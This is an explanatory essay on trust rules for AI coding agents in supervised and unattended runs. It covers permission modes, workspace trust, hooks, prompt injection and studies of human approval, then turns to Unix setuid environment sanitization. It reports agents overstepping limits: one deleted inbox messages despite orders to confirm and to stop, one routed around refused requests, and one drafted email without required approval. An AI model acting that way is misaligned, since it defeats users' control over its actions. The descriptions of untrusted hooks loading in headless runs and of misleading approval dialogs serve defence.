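# Should AI agents run under different trust rules when no human is watching?

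## Supervised runs, unattended runs and the rules that govern them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions towards a goal. To repair a failing test, for example, it might read the relevant files, edit a few of them and rerun the test, repeating this until the test passes or the agent stops. In a supervised run, a person is present to answer the agent's requests for permission. In an unattended run, a scheduler or another program starts the agent, often at night, and nobody is available to answer. People may review the outcome afterwards. The same product usually supports both kinds of run, but the rules on what the agent may load and do often differ between them, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident.

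### The parts of an agent

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, loads the configuration, gives the model its task, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Each requested action, such as running a command or editing a file, is a tool call. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the structure that determines what a model can access, how it may act and what constrains it. Trust rules therefore belong in the harness, which can block a tool call even when persuasive text has led the model to request it.

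Before a tool call runs, the harness can show a permission prompt asking a person to approve it. A setting called the permission mode determines which calls run immediately, which trigger a prompt and which the harness refuses. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, offers several modes. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a person has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In Auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, does that review instead. Another mode, which Anthropic suggests for locked-down pipelines, refuses everything that nobody approved in advance, except a set of read-only commands. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a process can reach, so its limits still apply after someone has approved a call.

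A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, such as the start of a session, without a request from the model. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends hooks for steps that must always happen, because the model doesn't control whether they run. An MCP server is a helper program that gives the agent extra tools, such as database access, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A project folder can define both, so anyone who downloads a stranger's folder may download commands along with it. Harnesses guard against this with workspace trust, a person's recorded decision to let a folder's configuration take effect. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, until someone makes that decision, the company's command-line agent Gemini CLI connects to no MCP servers, loads no custom commands and ignores the project's file of environment variables,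 which are named settings that programs read from their surroundings.

Besides configuration, attackers can use prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads, written to make it follow their instructions. The text may be in a code comment, a bug report or a web page. Claude Code's defences include permission prompts and a separate model call that usually summarises a web page so that the agent never reads the raw text. Anthropic still warns that no system is immune to every attack.

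### One pull request by day and one by night

Suppose a stranger opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code repository that the repository's maintainers can accept or decline. The maintainers want an agent to read the change, run the project's tests and write a review. A developer downloads the proposed code into a new folder, starts the agent in a terminal and stays at the keyboard.

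Suppose instead that the pull request waits until night. A scheduled job in the project's build pipeline, the system that automatically builds and tests the software, then gives the agent the same task. The job starts the harness in headless mode, meaning without an interactive interface. The job also holds a repository token, a credential that lets a program post comments and, if the token's permissions are broad enough, change the code.

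The supervised run at the desk is risky too, because a developer's account can usually reach private files, saved credentials and other projects. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before its file tools leave the working folder, but Anthropic points out that this boundary is itself a permission prompt, so a shell command the developer approves can write anywhere the account can. The nightly job, by contrast, may run on a machine that holds only the repository and the token. Running the tests is risky in both cases, since it executes code that the stranger may have changed.

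### What a run loads and what it may do

Two kinds of trust rule apply to the review. Input rules determine which configuration, code, instructions and credentials a run loads, and action rules determine which tool calls it may make. Workspace trust is mainly an input rule, while a permission mode is a set of action rules. Input rules matter most for inherited input, which is anything a run takes from its surroundings that wasn't supplied for the task, such as environment variables, project settings and approvals someone saved weeks ago.

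The distinction matters because the harness runs hooks automatically, not as tool calls. Even a run in the most cautious permission mode can therefore execute a stranger's hook if the input rules let the hook load.

Claude Code's trust checks differ greatly between supervised sessions and headless mode. In a supervised session, Claude Code shows a trust dialog in any folder the developer has not trusted before and asks for separate approval of the MCP servers that a project defines. In headless mode, it skips both checks. Anthropic acknowledges that such a run executes the project's hooks and connects its servers "even in a folder you've never trusted".

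Tool calls, by contrast, face stricter rules in headless runs. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode, where the classifier lets routine work through without a prompt. Headless runs start in Manual mode, and because nobody is there to ask, the harness denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the calling program grants it. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.302, some headless runs could start in auto mode by default, depending on whether the installation fetched the company's feature flags. So if the maintainers move their review from an interactive session to the nightly job and change nothing else, the stranger's configuration loads more easily, but the agent's tool calls are more likely to be denied.

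Anthropic also offers a "bare" mode that skips hooks, MCP servers and project instructions. It recommends this mode for scripts and plans to make it the default for headless runs. A bare run with the permission checks switched off would have the opposite profile, loading almost nothing from the folder and carrying out almost any call.

In other cases, the two kinds of rule depend on each other. Gemini CLI prompts before every tool call in an untrusted folder, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance everywhere else, so a decision about inputs also changes the rules for actions. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file sets the session to start in auto mode. Otherwise, whoever wrote a downloaded folder's settings could choose how closely the harness checks what happens there.

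### Four meanings of "no human is watching"

The phrase covers four conditions, and they need not occur together.

A run is unattended in the strict sense when nobody can answer a permission prompt, but the boundary is blurry. Claude Code's Remote Control feature connects a browser or phone to a process on the developer's own computer, without a cloud machine or sandbox. A developer who uses it to approve tool calls from a train is supervising the run. If the train enters a tunnel and the connection drops, the run becomes unattended even though no setting has changed. A program that embeds Claude Code can also answer the permission requests itself, so that every prompt gets a reply but no person sees any of them.

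A person may be available to answer prompts without reading along. For example, a developer may write email in one window while a session runs in a terminal in the background. A prompt would bring the developer back, but a mistake that triggers no prompt would go unnoticed. Auto mode has made this situation common. When Anthropic introduced it in March 2026, Claude Code still asked before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Many users had already turned these prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users grant even more freedom.

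Whether someone reviews the result is a separate question from whether someone watches the run. Zhou and colleagues distinguish approval before an action from review after it, where the agent acts first and a person inspects the outcome before anyone commits to it. A nightly job that writes code and leaves it as a pull request is reviewed this way in the morning. The code can still be rejected then, but any comment the job posted overnight is already public, and anything it sent over the network has already gone out. Conversely, a developer can attend a run and answer every prompt, yet let the agent publish straight to a live server without anyone reviewing the result.

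Another condition is who wrote the material the agent reads. A developer who tells an agent to work through the newest bug reports on a public project chooses the queue, but anyone can write the text in it. A nightly job on a private repository may read only files by known colleagues, even though no one is watching it. For prompt injection, this condition probably matters more than the other three, because an attacker first needs a way to put text in front of the agent. The absence of a supervisor does not provide one, though it does remove a person who might have caught the consequences.

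In the pull-request example, the nightly job meets all four conditions if it picks up new requests by itself and posts its review directly. It would meet only some of them if it saved its review as a draft for the maintainers, or took only requests that a maintainer had marked as ready. Which conditions a run meets can also change partway through. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes a feature of GitHub's Copilot that lets an agent session move between an app, a code editor, the command line and the web. If a harness checked for a human only at the start of such a session, the result could be wrong an hour later.

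### How common unattended runs have become

Nobody seems to have counted unattended runs directly. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measure. It covers the automated workflows of more than 196,000 repositories on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, and reports signs of coding agents in just over 6,000 of them, or about 3 percent. These agents review pull requests, sort incoming issues and modify code, so the nightly review is a typical case. Detection is good for workflows that use a ready-made agent component or the GitHub Agentic Workflows format, where a manual check confirmed 96.1 and 98.8 percent of matches respectively, but weaker for other kinds of evidence. Projects often remove agent workflows later, so 3 percent probably overstates the share with one running today. Projects also differ in the safeguards they declare.

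Much larger figures circulate, but they count attended and unattended work together. According to GitHub data reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40 percent in September, about 110 million in that month. Usage studies, by contrast, leave out unattended work. Anthropic analysed some 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but all of them were interactive, so the analysis excluded unattended runs such as nightly jobs.

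The products themselves are better evidence that agents now routinely run unattended. Anthropic's *Claude Code Documentation Map*, as of November 2026, lists tasks that start on a schedule, on a call from another program or on a GitHub event. It also lists set-up guides for two common build pipelines, and one heading reads "Let Claude run without you". A maintainer who wants the nightly review can set it up with standard features.

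### The question

Whether input rules should change when nobody can answer a permission prompt is a separate question from whether action rules should. Each kind could be stricter, looser or the same in an unattended run, which gives nine possible combinations. Claude Code's headless mode is one of them, with looser input rules and stricter action rules.

In an unattended run, the developer who would have looked at the stranger's folder is asleep, which is a reason to load less from it. But whoever set up the job may have vouched for the repository then, and nobody reviews anything while the harness waits overnight for approval. Unix offers a partial precedent. It has long made setuid programs, which run with their owner's authority instead of the user's, discard parts of the environment they inherit, whether or not anyone is at the terminal. One recent warning is a flaw in Gemini CLI that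 arose because its headless and interactive modes followed different trust rules.

Attendance may also be the wrong test. If the danger depends mainly on who wrote the material and what the run's credentials can do, a rule based on attendance would hold up a harmless unattended job on a private repository, while allowing a developer at the keyboard to open a stranger's code on a laptop full of passwords.

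## How much protection human approval gives

The case for stricter rules on unattended runs assumes that a developer watching the run would catch problems. The developer may know where a folder came from, which the harness can't work out from the files. They can also judge a single tool call when a permission prompt appears, stop a run that is going wrong, and take responsibility for what they approved. Researchers have mostly studied how well people judge single actions, and the results are largely discouraging.

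### Judging one action at a time

Claude Code users approve nearly all of the agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 percent in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97 percent in August 2026. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because if 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them. To measure how much protection human approval gives, someone has to plant requests that a careful person would refuse and count how many are refused.

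Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid professional testers in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a single permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic published the result while arguing for replacing manual approval with a classifier. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, so developers at work may well refuse more often. But even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

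People did much better in an experiment with a different kind of decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and let through 94.1 percent of the required actions. Nearly a third of their mistaken approvals were for one action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would probably welcome. If that call is excluded, they blocked about 68 percent of the overreach.

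Several differences could explain the gap between 14 and 60 percent. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. More than a third of the actions in Yan's day were overreach, so participants had reason to look for it. The session took only about 11 minutes. A developer who approves shell commands while reviewing a pull request is probably more like Anthropic's testers than Yan's participants.

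Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), these 35 participants could tell the assistant to go ahead, to ask or never to do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The prompts included 56 overreaching actions that participants had earlier said they would never want, and they approved 24 of these. The experiment can't show why this group approved more than the others, because its members saw prompts only where their own rules called for them. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

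### Habituation

People respond less to a signal the more often it recurs without consequence, an effect called habituation. A developer who has approved forty harmless commands has learned that the next one is probably not worth reading. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Developers describe the same decline in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar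 requests. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the true figures may be worse.

However, roughly three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This scrutiny would help with dangerous actions that look dangerous, but not with those that resemble earlier routine requests.

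Many users switch off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to cover almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let actions through automatically. An attended run therefore often has no more human approval than an unattended one.

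People who review an agent's finished work in the morning may also become habituated. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They consider habituation more likely because the reviewers whose approval rates rose were also the ones who commented less.

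### Fewer and more informative prompts

Bad results from frequent prompts don't prove that people are bad judges. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a run. They argue for improving human participation where it is poor, mainly because users leave a lot unsaid. An instruction to fix a bug doesn't specify which other systems the agent may touch, and no model, however capable, can recover a preference the user never expressed. They also point out that every product they examined in April 2026 kept people involved in security decisions. That evidence is weaker now that Claude Code uses a classifier by default, but the argument about missing information doesn't depend on it.

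Wang and colleagues cite browser warnings about invalid security certificates as a precedent. Most users ignored the early versions. Researchers then simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice the default. Wang and colleagues report that compliance and security then improved dramatically. They also describe RTBAS, an experimental system that asks for confirmation only when an action looks risky. In controlled tests, it prevented every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2 percent.

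Claude Code's figures fit this view. Users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Plans come up less often and describe a whole approach. The 39 percent rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure security, because a developer may reject a plan only because another design would be better.

Asking people for approval less often may not be enough by itself, though. A third group in Yan's experiment saw only 10 prompts, because a model had already cleared the other 8 actions. This group approved 46 percent of the overreach, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen decisions may be too few to tire anyone, so the comparison doesn't refute the case for fewer prompts, but it is a reason to look at what the prompts contain.

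Many prompts don't give the user enough information to decide, as happened in 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. A short command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is in the script. A prompt to run the pull request's tests also doesn't show what the stranger changed inside them. Approval protects the user only to the extent that the dialog shows what will happen. *GhostApproval*, a security disclosure published by Wiz in July 2026, describes coding assistants whose dialogs named a harmless project file when the edit would change a different file outside the project.

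People also can't be relied on to notice when they have missed something. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defects.

AI agents may act without asking for approval even when the user is present. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. These agents tended either to ask often or to rely on automatic decisions that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode,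 which operates a remote browser, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the user had selected "Needs approval".

Of the 21 research proposals, twelve were designed to spare users the work of writing detailed rules, and twelve enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgement. None fully combined both features with formally precise rules. An organisation can also manage its reviewers instead of its prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time and moving them between tasks, though a developer working alone has nobody to swap with.

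### Knowing the folder, stopping the run and taking responsibility

A developer who has just downloaded a stranger's pull request knows that a stranger wrote it, but none of the experiments above tested how well people use this knowledge when answering a harness's folder-trust prompt. This prompt appears once per folder instead of dozens of times per session, so habituation should be weaker, though someone who opens new folders all day may still approve without thinking. A person can also answer in advance, while setting up the nightly job, but they can't then take into account pull requests written later.

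Stopping a run requires someone to be there. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also turn on full automatic approval in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share among new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, stepping in when needed instead of approving each step.

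Most of these interruptions seem to be about the quality of the work. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, at 17 percent. An interruption also has to arrive in time, and an agent can send a message or delete a file before anyone has read what it is doing. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Refusing individual requests gives even less protection. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

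Of the protections human approval gives, responsibility depends least on someone being present. When Wiz reported the misleading dialogs, Anthropic replied that the case fell outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Wiz objected that consent means little if the dialog leaves out what matters. Claude Code now warns about such edits, but the exchange shows that responsibility is a limited safeguard, since it determines who answers for an edit but doesn't undo it. People may be more careful when they know they will have to answer for mistakes, and 31 percent of the survey's respondents scrutinise requests more at work than on personal projects. But a person who configures a nightly job can be just as responsible for it without being there when it runs.

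### What is lost when the person leaves

How much protection is lost without a person depends on what happens to the calls that would have triggered a prompt. If the harness refuses them, the run loses some useful work but no safety. If they all go ahead, then at the rate Anthropic measured, 100 of 100 dangerous commands would run instead of 86, an increase of about a sixth. Late in a long session, 95 would run even with a person present. The loss is far larger for the decisions in Yan's experiment, where 40 of 100 overreaching actions got past a person who reviewed each one. Without that person, two and a half times as many would go through. These are rough figures from artificial settings, but they suggest that the kind of decision matters more than whether someone is there.

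The loss of protection is probably largest for decisions that are rare, easy to understand and dependent on something only the user knows, such as whether to publish a message, delete data, spend money or open private files. In Yan's experiment, the participants who reviewed every action refused the public post about travelling 79 percent of the time, more often than any other overreach. Human attention also matters where mistakes could do serious harm. Anthropic conceded in March that switching to its classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

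Agents may take few enough irreversible actions for a person to consider each one properly. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, though a model classified the calls and couldn't always see the context.

People could also settle some of these decisions before they leave. More than 60 percent of the practitioners surveyed would never let an agent read sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it full administrator rights, so no one needs to be present to enforce those refusals. But Yan's participants settled only 26 of their 140 rules in advance and left the rest to be decided at the time, which isn't possible in an unattended run.

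In the pull-request review, then, the developer adds little protection by approving the twentieth test command. But the developer knows that a stranger wrote the change, and would have a fair chance of noticing if the agent asked to publish something nobody had requested.

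## How Unix programs with borrowed authority treat their environment

Some input rules don't depend on anyone's judgement when a program runs. For example, Unix applies its rule for setuid programs, which borrow their owner's authority, before they begin their work.

### Settings from one user, authority from another

Every running program, or process, has environment variables, which record settings such as the folder for temporary files or the user's preferred language. The full set is called the process's environment, and a process normally passes a copy of it to each program it starts. A setting from a user's login session can therefore reach a program several steps away whose author never expected it.

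Each process also has two user IDs. The real user ID identifies the person who started it. The effective user ID determines what the kernel, the core of the operating system, lets the process do. The two are normally the same, but when someone runs a program file marked with the setuid bit, the kernel keeps that person's ID as the real one and makes the file owner's ID the effective one.

Password records on Unix belong to root, the administrator account, and ordinary users can't edit them. To change a password, a user usually runs a program that also belongs to root. The program's setuid bit lends it root's authority, so the user can change one entry, but only in the way the program's code allows. The setgid bit similarly lends a program the authority of a group.

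This arrangement is safe only if the user can't alter what the program does, but environment variables offer a way to do that. Most programs contain only part of the code they need and take the rest from shared libraries, which a helper called the loader finds when the program starts. According to *ld.so(8)*, the manual page for the Linux loader, the variable LD_LIBRARY_PATH lists folders to search for libraries before the standard ones. LD_PRELOAD names libraries to load before all others, and their functions can replace functions of the same name in other libraries. Developers use these variables to test a new version of a library without installing it.

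In an ordinary program, the variables give the user no new power because the substituted code runs with the user's own authority. In a setuid program that belongs to root, the same code would run as root, so the user could do more than change a password. An advisory on the mailing list of the security project Openwall (2023) describes the loader's handling of such variables as "a fertile source of vulnerabilities".

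### One program start, step by step

Suppose a user runs the password program from a session in which LD_PRELOAD names a library in the user's own folder.

The kernel works out the new process's identities and checks whether the process has authority that the user lacks. The usual sign is a difference between its real and effective user IDs or group IDs. If the user isn't root, the kernel also considers whether the program file confers capabilities, which are separate pieces of root's power, such as permission to reconfigure the network. A Linux security module, an extension that enforces additional access rules, can trigger the same treatment on other grounds.

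The kernel then records the result in the AT_SECURE entry of the auxiliary vector, a table in the new process's memory. A nonzero value means that the program should be treated securely, according to the manual page *getauxval(3)*.

The loader runs before the program's own code and reads this entry. If the value isn't zero, the loader switches to secure-execution mode, in which it ignores or restricts the variables on a fixed list and deletes them from the environment. The program in the example therefore starts with the system's own libraries and without LD_PRELOAD in its environment.

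The list contains more than 20 variables, and many of them have nothing to do with the loader:

| Variable | What it controls |
|---|---|
| LD_LIBRARY_PATH | Folders to search for libraries before the standard ones |
| LD_PRELOAD | Libraries to load before all others |
| LD_AUDIT | Libraries that monitor the loader's work |
| LD_DEBUG_OUTPUT | File that receives the loader's debugging messages |
| GCONV_PATH | Folders with modules that convert between character encodings |
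| MALLOC_TRACE | File that receives a log of memory use |
| HOSTALIASES | File of alternative names for computers on the network |
| TMPDIR | Folder for temporary files |
| TZDIR | Folder with time-zone data |

LD_AUDIT and GCONV_PATH can load outside code, much as LD_PRELOAD does. Most of the other variables don't load code but would still be dangerous. If a program running as root wrote its log wherever MALLOC_TRACE pointed, a user could make it overwrite a file the user had no permission to change.

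The loader is part of glibc, the C library that most Linux distributions use. In secure-execution mode, it ignores LD_LIBRARY_PATH completely but still honours LD_PRELOAD for libraries that are in the standard folders and have the setuid bit set, which few libraries do.

Deleting the variables, rather than just ignoring them, matters when the program starts another program. Suppose a setuid program sets both its real and effective user IDs to root and then runs a helper. Because the helper's two IDs match, the kernel leaves AT_SECURE at zero. The helper has root's full authority, but its loader would apply any dangerous variable still in the environment.

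The glibc developers also considered child processes in a 2017 change, archived by Sourceware, which hosts the project. They made setuid programs delete GLIBC_TUNABLES, a variable that adjusts the library's internal workings, such as how it allocates memory, even when the program's build of glibc didn't support it. Such a program was not at risk itself, but a child process might use a build that did support the variable.

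None of these steps checks whether a person is at the terminal. If a user's scheduled job starts the password program, the kernel sets AT_SECURE as it does when the user types the command.

### Why programs rely on the kernel's answer

A program could instead compare its own real and effective IDs, but that would miss cases involving capabilities and security modules. Even the loader's manual once mentioned only setuid and setgid programs, although glibc's source code covered other cases, as Guseva (2015) pointed out in *ld.so.8*.

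The IDs may also have changed by the time a library function compares them, because the function can run long after the program starts. If the program has since switched both IDs to root, the function would find no difference and might trust a variable that an ordinary user had set. OpenBSD's *ISSETUGID(2)* (2015) gives this as the reason low-level libraries can't determine for themselves whether they are running with elevated privileges.

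The kernel avoids this problem because it makes the comparison when it grants the authority. In *AT_SECURE auxv entry*, Smalley introduced the flag to Linux and credited Roland McGrath with the idea. Smalley wrote that new programs could "simply obey" the flag instead of applying their own tests. The change also let security modules request secure mode or override the older ID-based test.

A user gains nothing by forging the auxiliary vector. Weimer (2014) explained in *secure_getenv() does not seem to properly detect if an environment is secure* that the kernel writes this table when it starts the program. A user can imitate that start-up procedure without the kernel and supply a false table, but the program then gains no extra authority.

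Programmers can use the kernel's secure-execution check through the function secure_getenv. The ordinary function, getenv, returns the value of an environment variable. According to *getenv(3)*, secure_getenv does the same in a normal process but returns nothing if the program started in secure-execution mode. It is meant for general-purpose libraries, whose developers can't predict whether a setuid program will use their code. It first appeared in glibc 2.17 and was added to POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, in the 2024 edition.

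BSD Unix systems have issetugid, a function that checks a process for borrowed authority and returns yes or no. The programmer decides how to handle each environment variable. The function first appeared in OpenBSD 2.0. There, the result depends on how the process started, and later changes to its IDs don't affect it. A copy of the process inherits the result, but the kernel works out a new one when the process starts another program file. The version in NetBSD's *issetugid(2)* (2012) also returns yes if the process has changed any of its IDs since it started. NetBSD describes such a process as "tainted" and advises programmers to treat getenv's results with suspicion.

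A marker also needs a safe default for when it is missing. Before glibc 2.19, a program that looked up the AT_SECURE marker with getauxval got zero both when the process was ordinary and when the entry didn't exist. Cook (2014), in *implement issetugid(2)*, objected that a failed lookup therefore switched the protection off. Cook proposed adding to musl, a smaller alternative to glibc, a version of issetugid that defaulted to secure mode whenever it couldn't find the entry. An ordinary program might then lose a few settings it could safely have used, but that is much less harmful than a privileged program trusting settings from an untrusted user.

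The kernel can also be wrong. Its developers had to correct a related check in 2025 (*capabilities update for v6.17-rc1*, 2025). The check had treated a difference between real and effective IDs as proof that the credentials had just changed, which caused trouble for processes that legitimately kept two different IDs. But because the check was in the kernel, the developers could fix it there instead of finding and fixing a slightly different version in every program.

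### Removing listed variables or keeping only listed ones

The list in glibc is a denylist, so the loader removes only the variables on it, whereas an allowlist would remove every variable not on it.

The best-known allowlist for environment variables belongs to sudo, a command that lets authorised users run other programs as root or as another user. Sudo is itself a setuid program, so the loader removes the variables on its own list before sudo starts. But sudo then launches another program. Because that program's real and effective IDs match, the kernel doesn't put it in secure-execution mode, so sudo has to clean the environment itself.

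According to *sudoers(5)*, the manual for sudo's standard policy, the env_reset setting is on by default and gives the new program a fresh, minimal environment. Sudo sets basic variables, such as the home folder and user name, to match the account the program will run as. It copies a few others from the user's environment, such as the terminal type, if the policy permits them, and the administrator can permit more. Sudo also checks some values, because a permitted variable could hold a dangerous one. For example, it removes any variable whose value bash might interpret as a function, unless the policy explicitly allows both the name and the value.

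If an administrator turns env_reset off, sudo switches to a denylist and passes on every variable the policy doesn't forbid. The manual advises against this because "it is not possible to block all potentially dangerous environment variables". Languages such as Python and Perl have their own variables that set where a program finds its modules. In a script that runs as root, these can be as dangerous as LD_PRELOAD, but they aren't on glibc's list.

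A denylist also needs constant maintenance. Builds of glibc that supported GLIBC_TUNABLES long tried to remove some of the variable's settings in setuid programs and keep others. In November 2023, after a vulnerability in the code that read the variable, Zanella (2023) asked in *Improve loader environment variable handling* whether setuid programs should filter such settings or disable them all. The developers chose to disable them and added GLIBC_TUNABLES to the list of variables to remove.

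An allowlist's mistakes are easier to notice, because they break things that used to work. This has become visible with sudo-rs, a newer version of sudo written in Rust, whose env_reset setting can't be turned off, according to Debian's *sudoers.5.man*. Ubuntu, one of the most widely used Linux distributions, made sudo-rs its default in October 2025 and kept it in the long-term release of April 2026, according to Schoolderman (2026) in *Three years of Rusty sudo*.

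Many existing scripts told sudo to pass on the user's entire environment, which sudo-rs refuses to do. The automated builds of Git, the version-control system, failed on the new Ubuntu release for this reason, and a developer proposed going back to the original sudo (Git mailing list, *ci*, 2025).

Users and maintainers disagreed about whether the breakage was worth it. Johnsson (2025), in *sudo-rs is missing the '-E' argument*, told Ubuntu users to name each variable they wanted to keep, and expected this to work wherever scripts had passed on everything. Dabrowski (2025) replied within minutes in the same discussion that "functionality comes before security" and that thousands of scripts would never change. Both may be right, since naming the variables is a small edit for someone who maintains a script, but many scripts have no active maintainer. The Git proposal also points to a security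 risk, since a rule that breaks too much can send people back to a tool with looser rules.

### The dispute over partial cleaning

Developers agree that a privileged program shouldn't obey variables such as LD_PRELOAD. They disagree about whether the C library should also delete them.

In August 2011, the security developer Solar Designer asked on musl's mailing list whether musl should delete the environment variables it ignored, as a modified glibc in his own Linux distribution already did. He was thinking of programs like sudo, which start another program that is still privileged although the C library no longer detects it. If sudo or a similar program doesn't clean the environment first, the library will at least have removed the variables that it would itself obey in the second program.

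A few days earlier, Rich Felker, musl's main developer, had argued in *LD_PRELOAD and RTLD_NEXT support* (Felker, 2011) that the only safe course for a privileged program is to ignore everything the user controls in the initial environment. He called glibc's exception for specially marked LD_PRELOAD libraries misguided because it had very few legitimate uses and nobody could foresee which future kernel changes might turn it into a serious security hole.

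But Felker didn't want the library to delete the variables it ignored. In *env vars in SUID/SGID programs* (Felker, 2011), he replied to Solar Designer that a C library (libc) can't remove dangerous variables it doesn't recognize. Deletion also interferes with correct programs. A typical setuid program performs one privileged operation, gives up its extra authority and continues as the ordinary user, whose choice of temporary folder should then apply again. A program that stays privileged and starts other programs has to clear the entire environment itself, and "anything else is dangerous, whatever libc does".

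The following year, Felker went further and argued in a glibc bug report, *environment cleaning of unsecvars by setuid/gid programs not documented* (Jaeger and Felker, 2012), that partial cleaning makes some programs less secure. Programmers who see the library removing variables may forget to build their own allowlist, or assume that they don't need one. The variables of other libraries and applications then stay in the environment.

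Developers have documented how glibc's deletion of environment variables inconveniences correct programs. Below Felker's comment, a Google developer wrote that he had recently had to write a small program entirely in assembly language, the lowest-level form of code, just to stop glibc from deleting variables. An earlier complaint concerned "at", a setuid program that saves a user's environment and later runs a command with it. Vas Dias (2004) reported to Fedora, a Linux distribution, that the saved environment lacked the user's library folders. The command runs with only the user's own authority, so the deletion broke the job without protecting anyone. The glibc developer Jakub Jelinek closed the report, replying that this was a security measure and that every Unix he knew of did the same.

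There is less evidence that deletion gives programmers false confidence. Felker named no program whose author had skipped the cleaning because glibc did part of it, and without such cases it is hard to say whether deletion prevents more mistakes than it encourages. Poor documentation did make the misunderstanding more likely, though. Vas Dias could find no description of the behaviour in 2004, and the bug report in which Felker commented had been open since 2007 because the manual didn't explain it. Kerrisk eventually added to *ld.so.8* that the loader removes the variables as well as ignoring them, and listed those that the loader itself doesn't use.

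Deletion by the library seems worth keeping as a backstop for programs that don't clean up their environment, even if correct programs lose some convenience. It can't replace the program's own allowlist, as Felker insisted. Sudo already has both protections, because the loader deletes the variables on its list and env_reset then builds a new environment for the command.

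## Failures of environment sanitization since the 1990s

Environment sanitization means removing or ignoring inherited settings before a program with more authority uses them. On Unix it has failed repeatedly, even in programs whose developers knew which attack they were guarding against.

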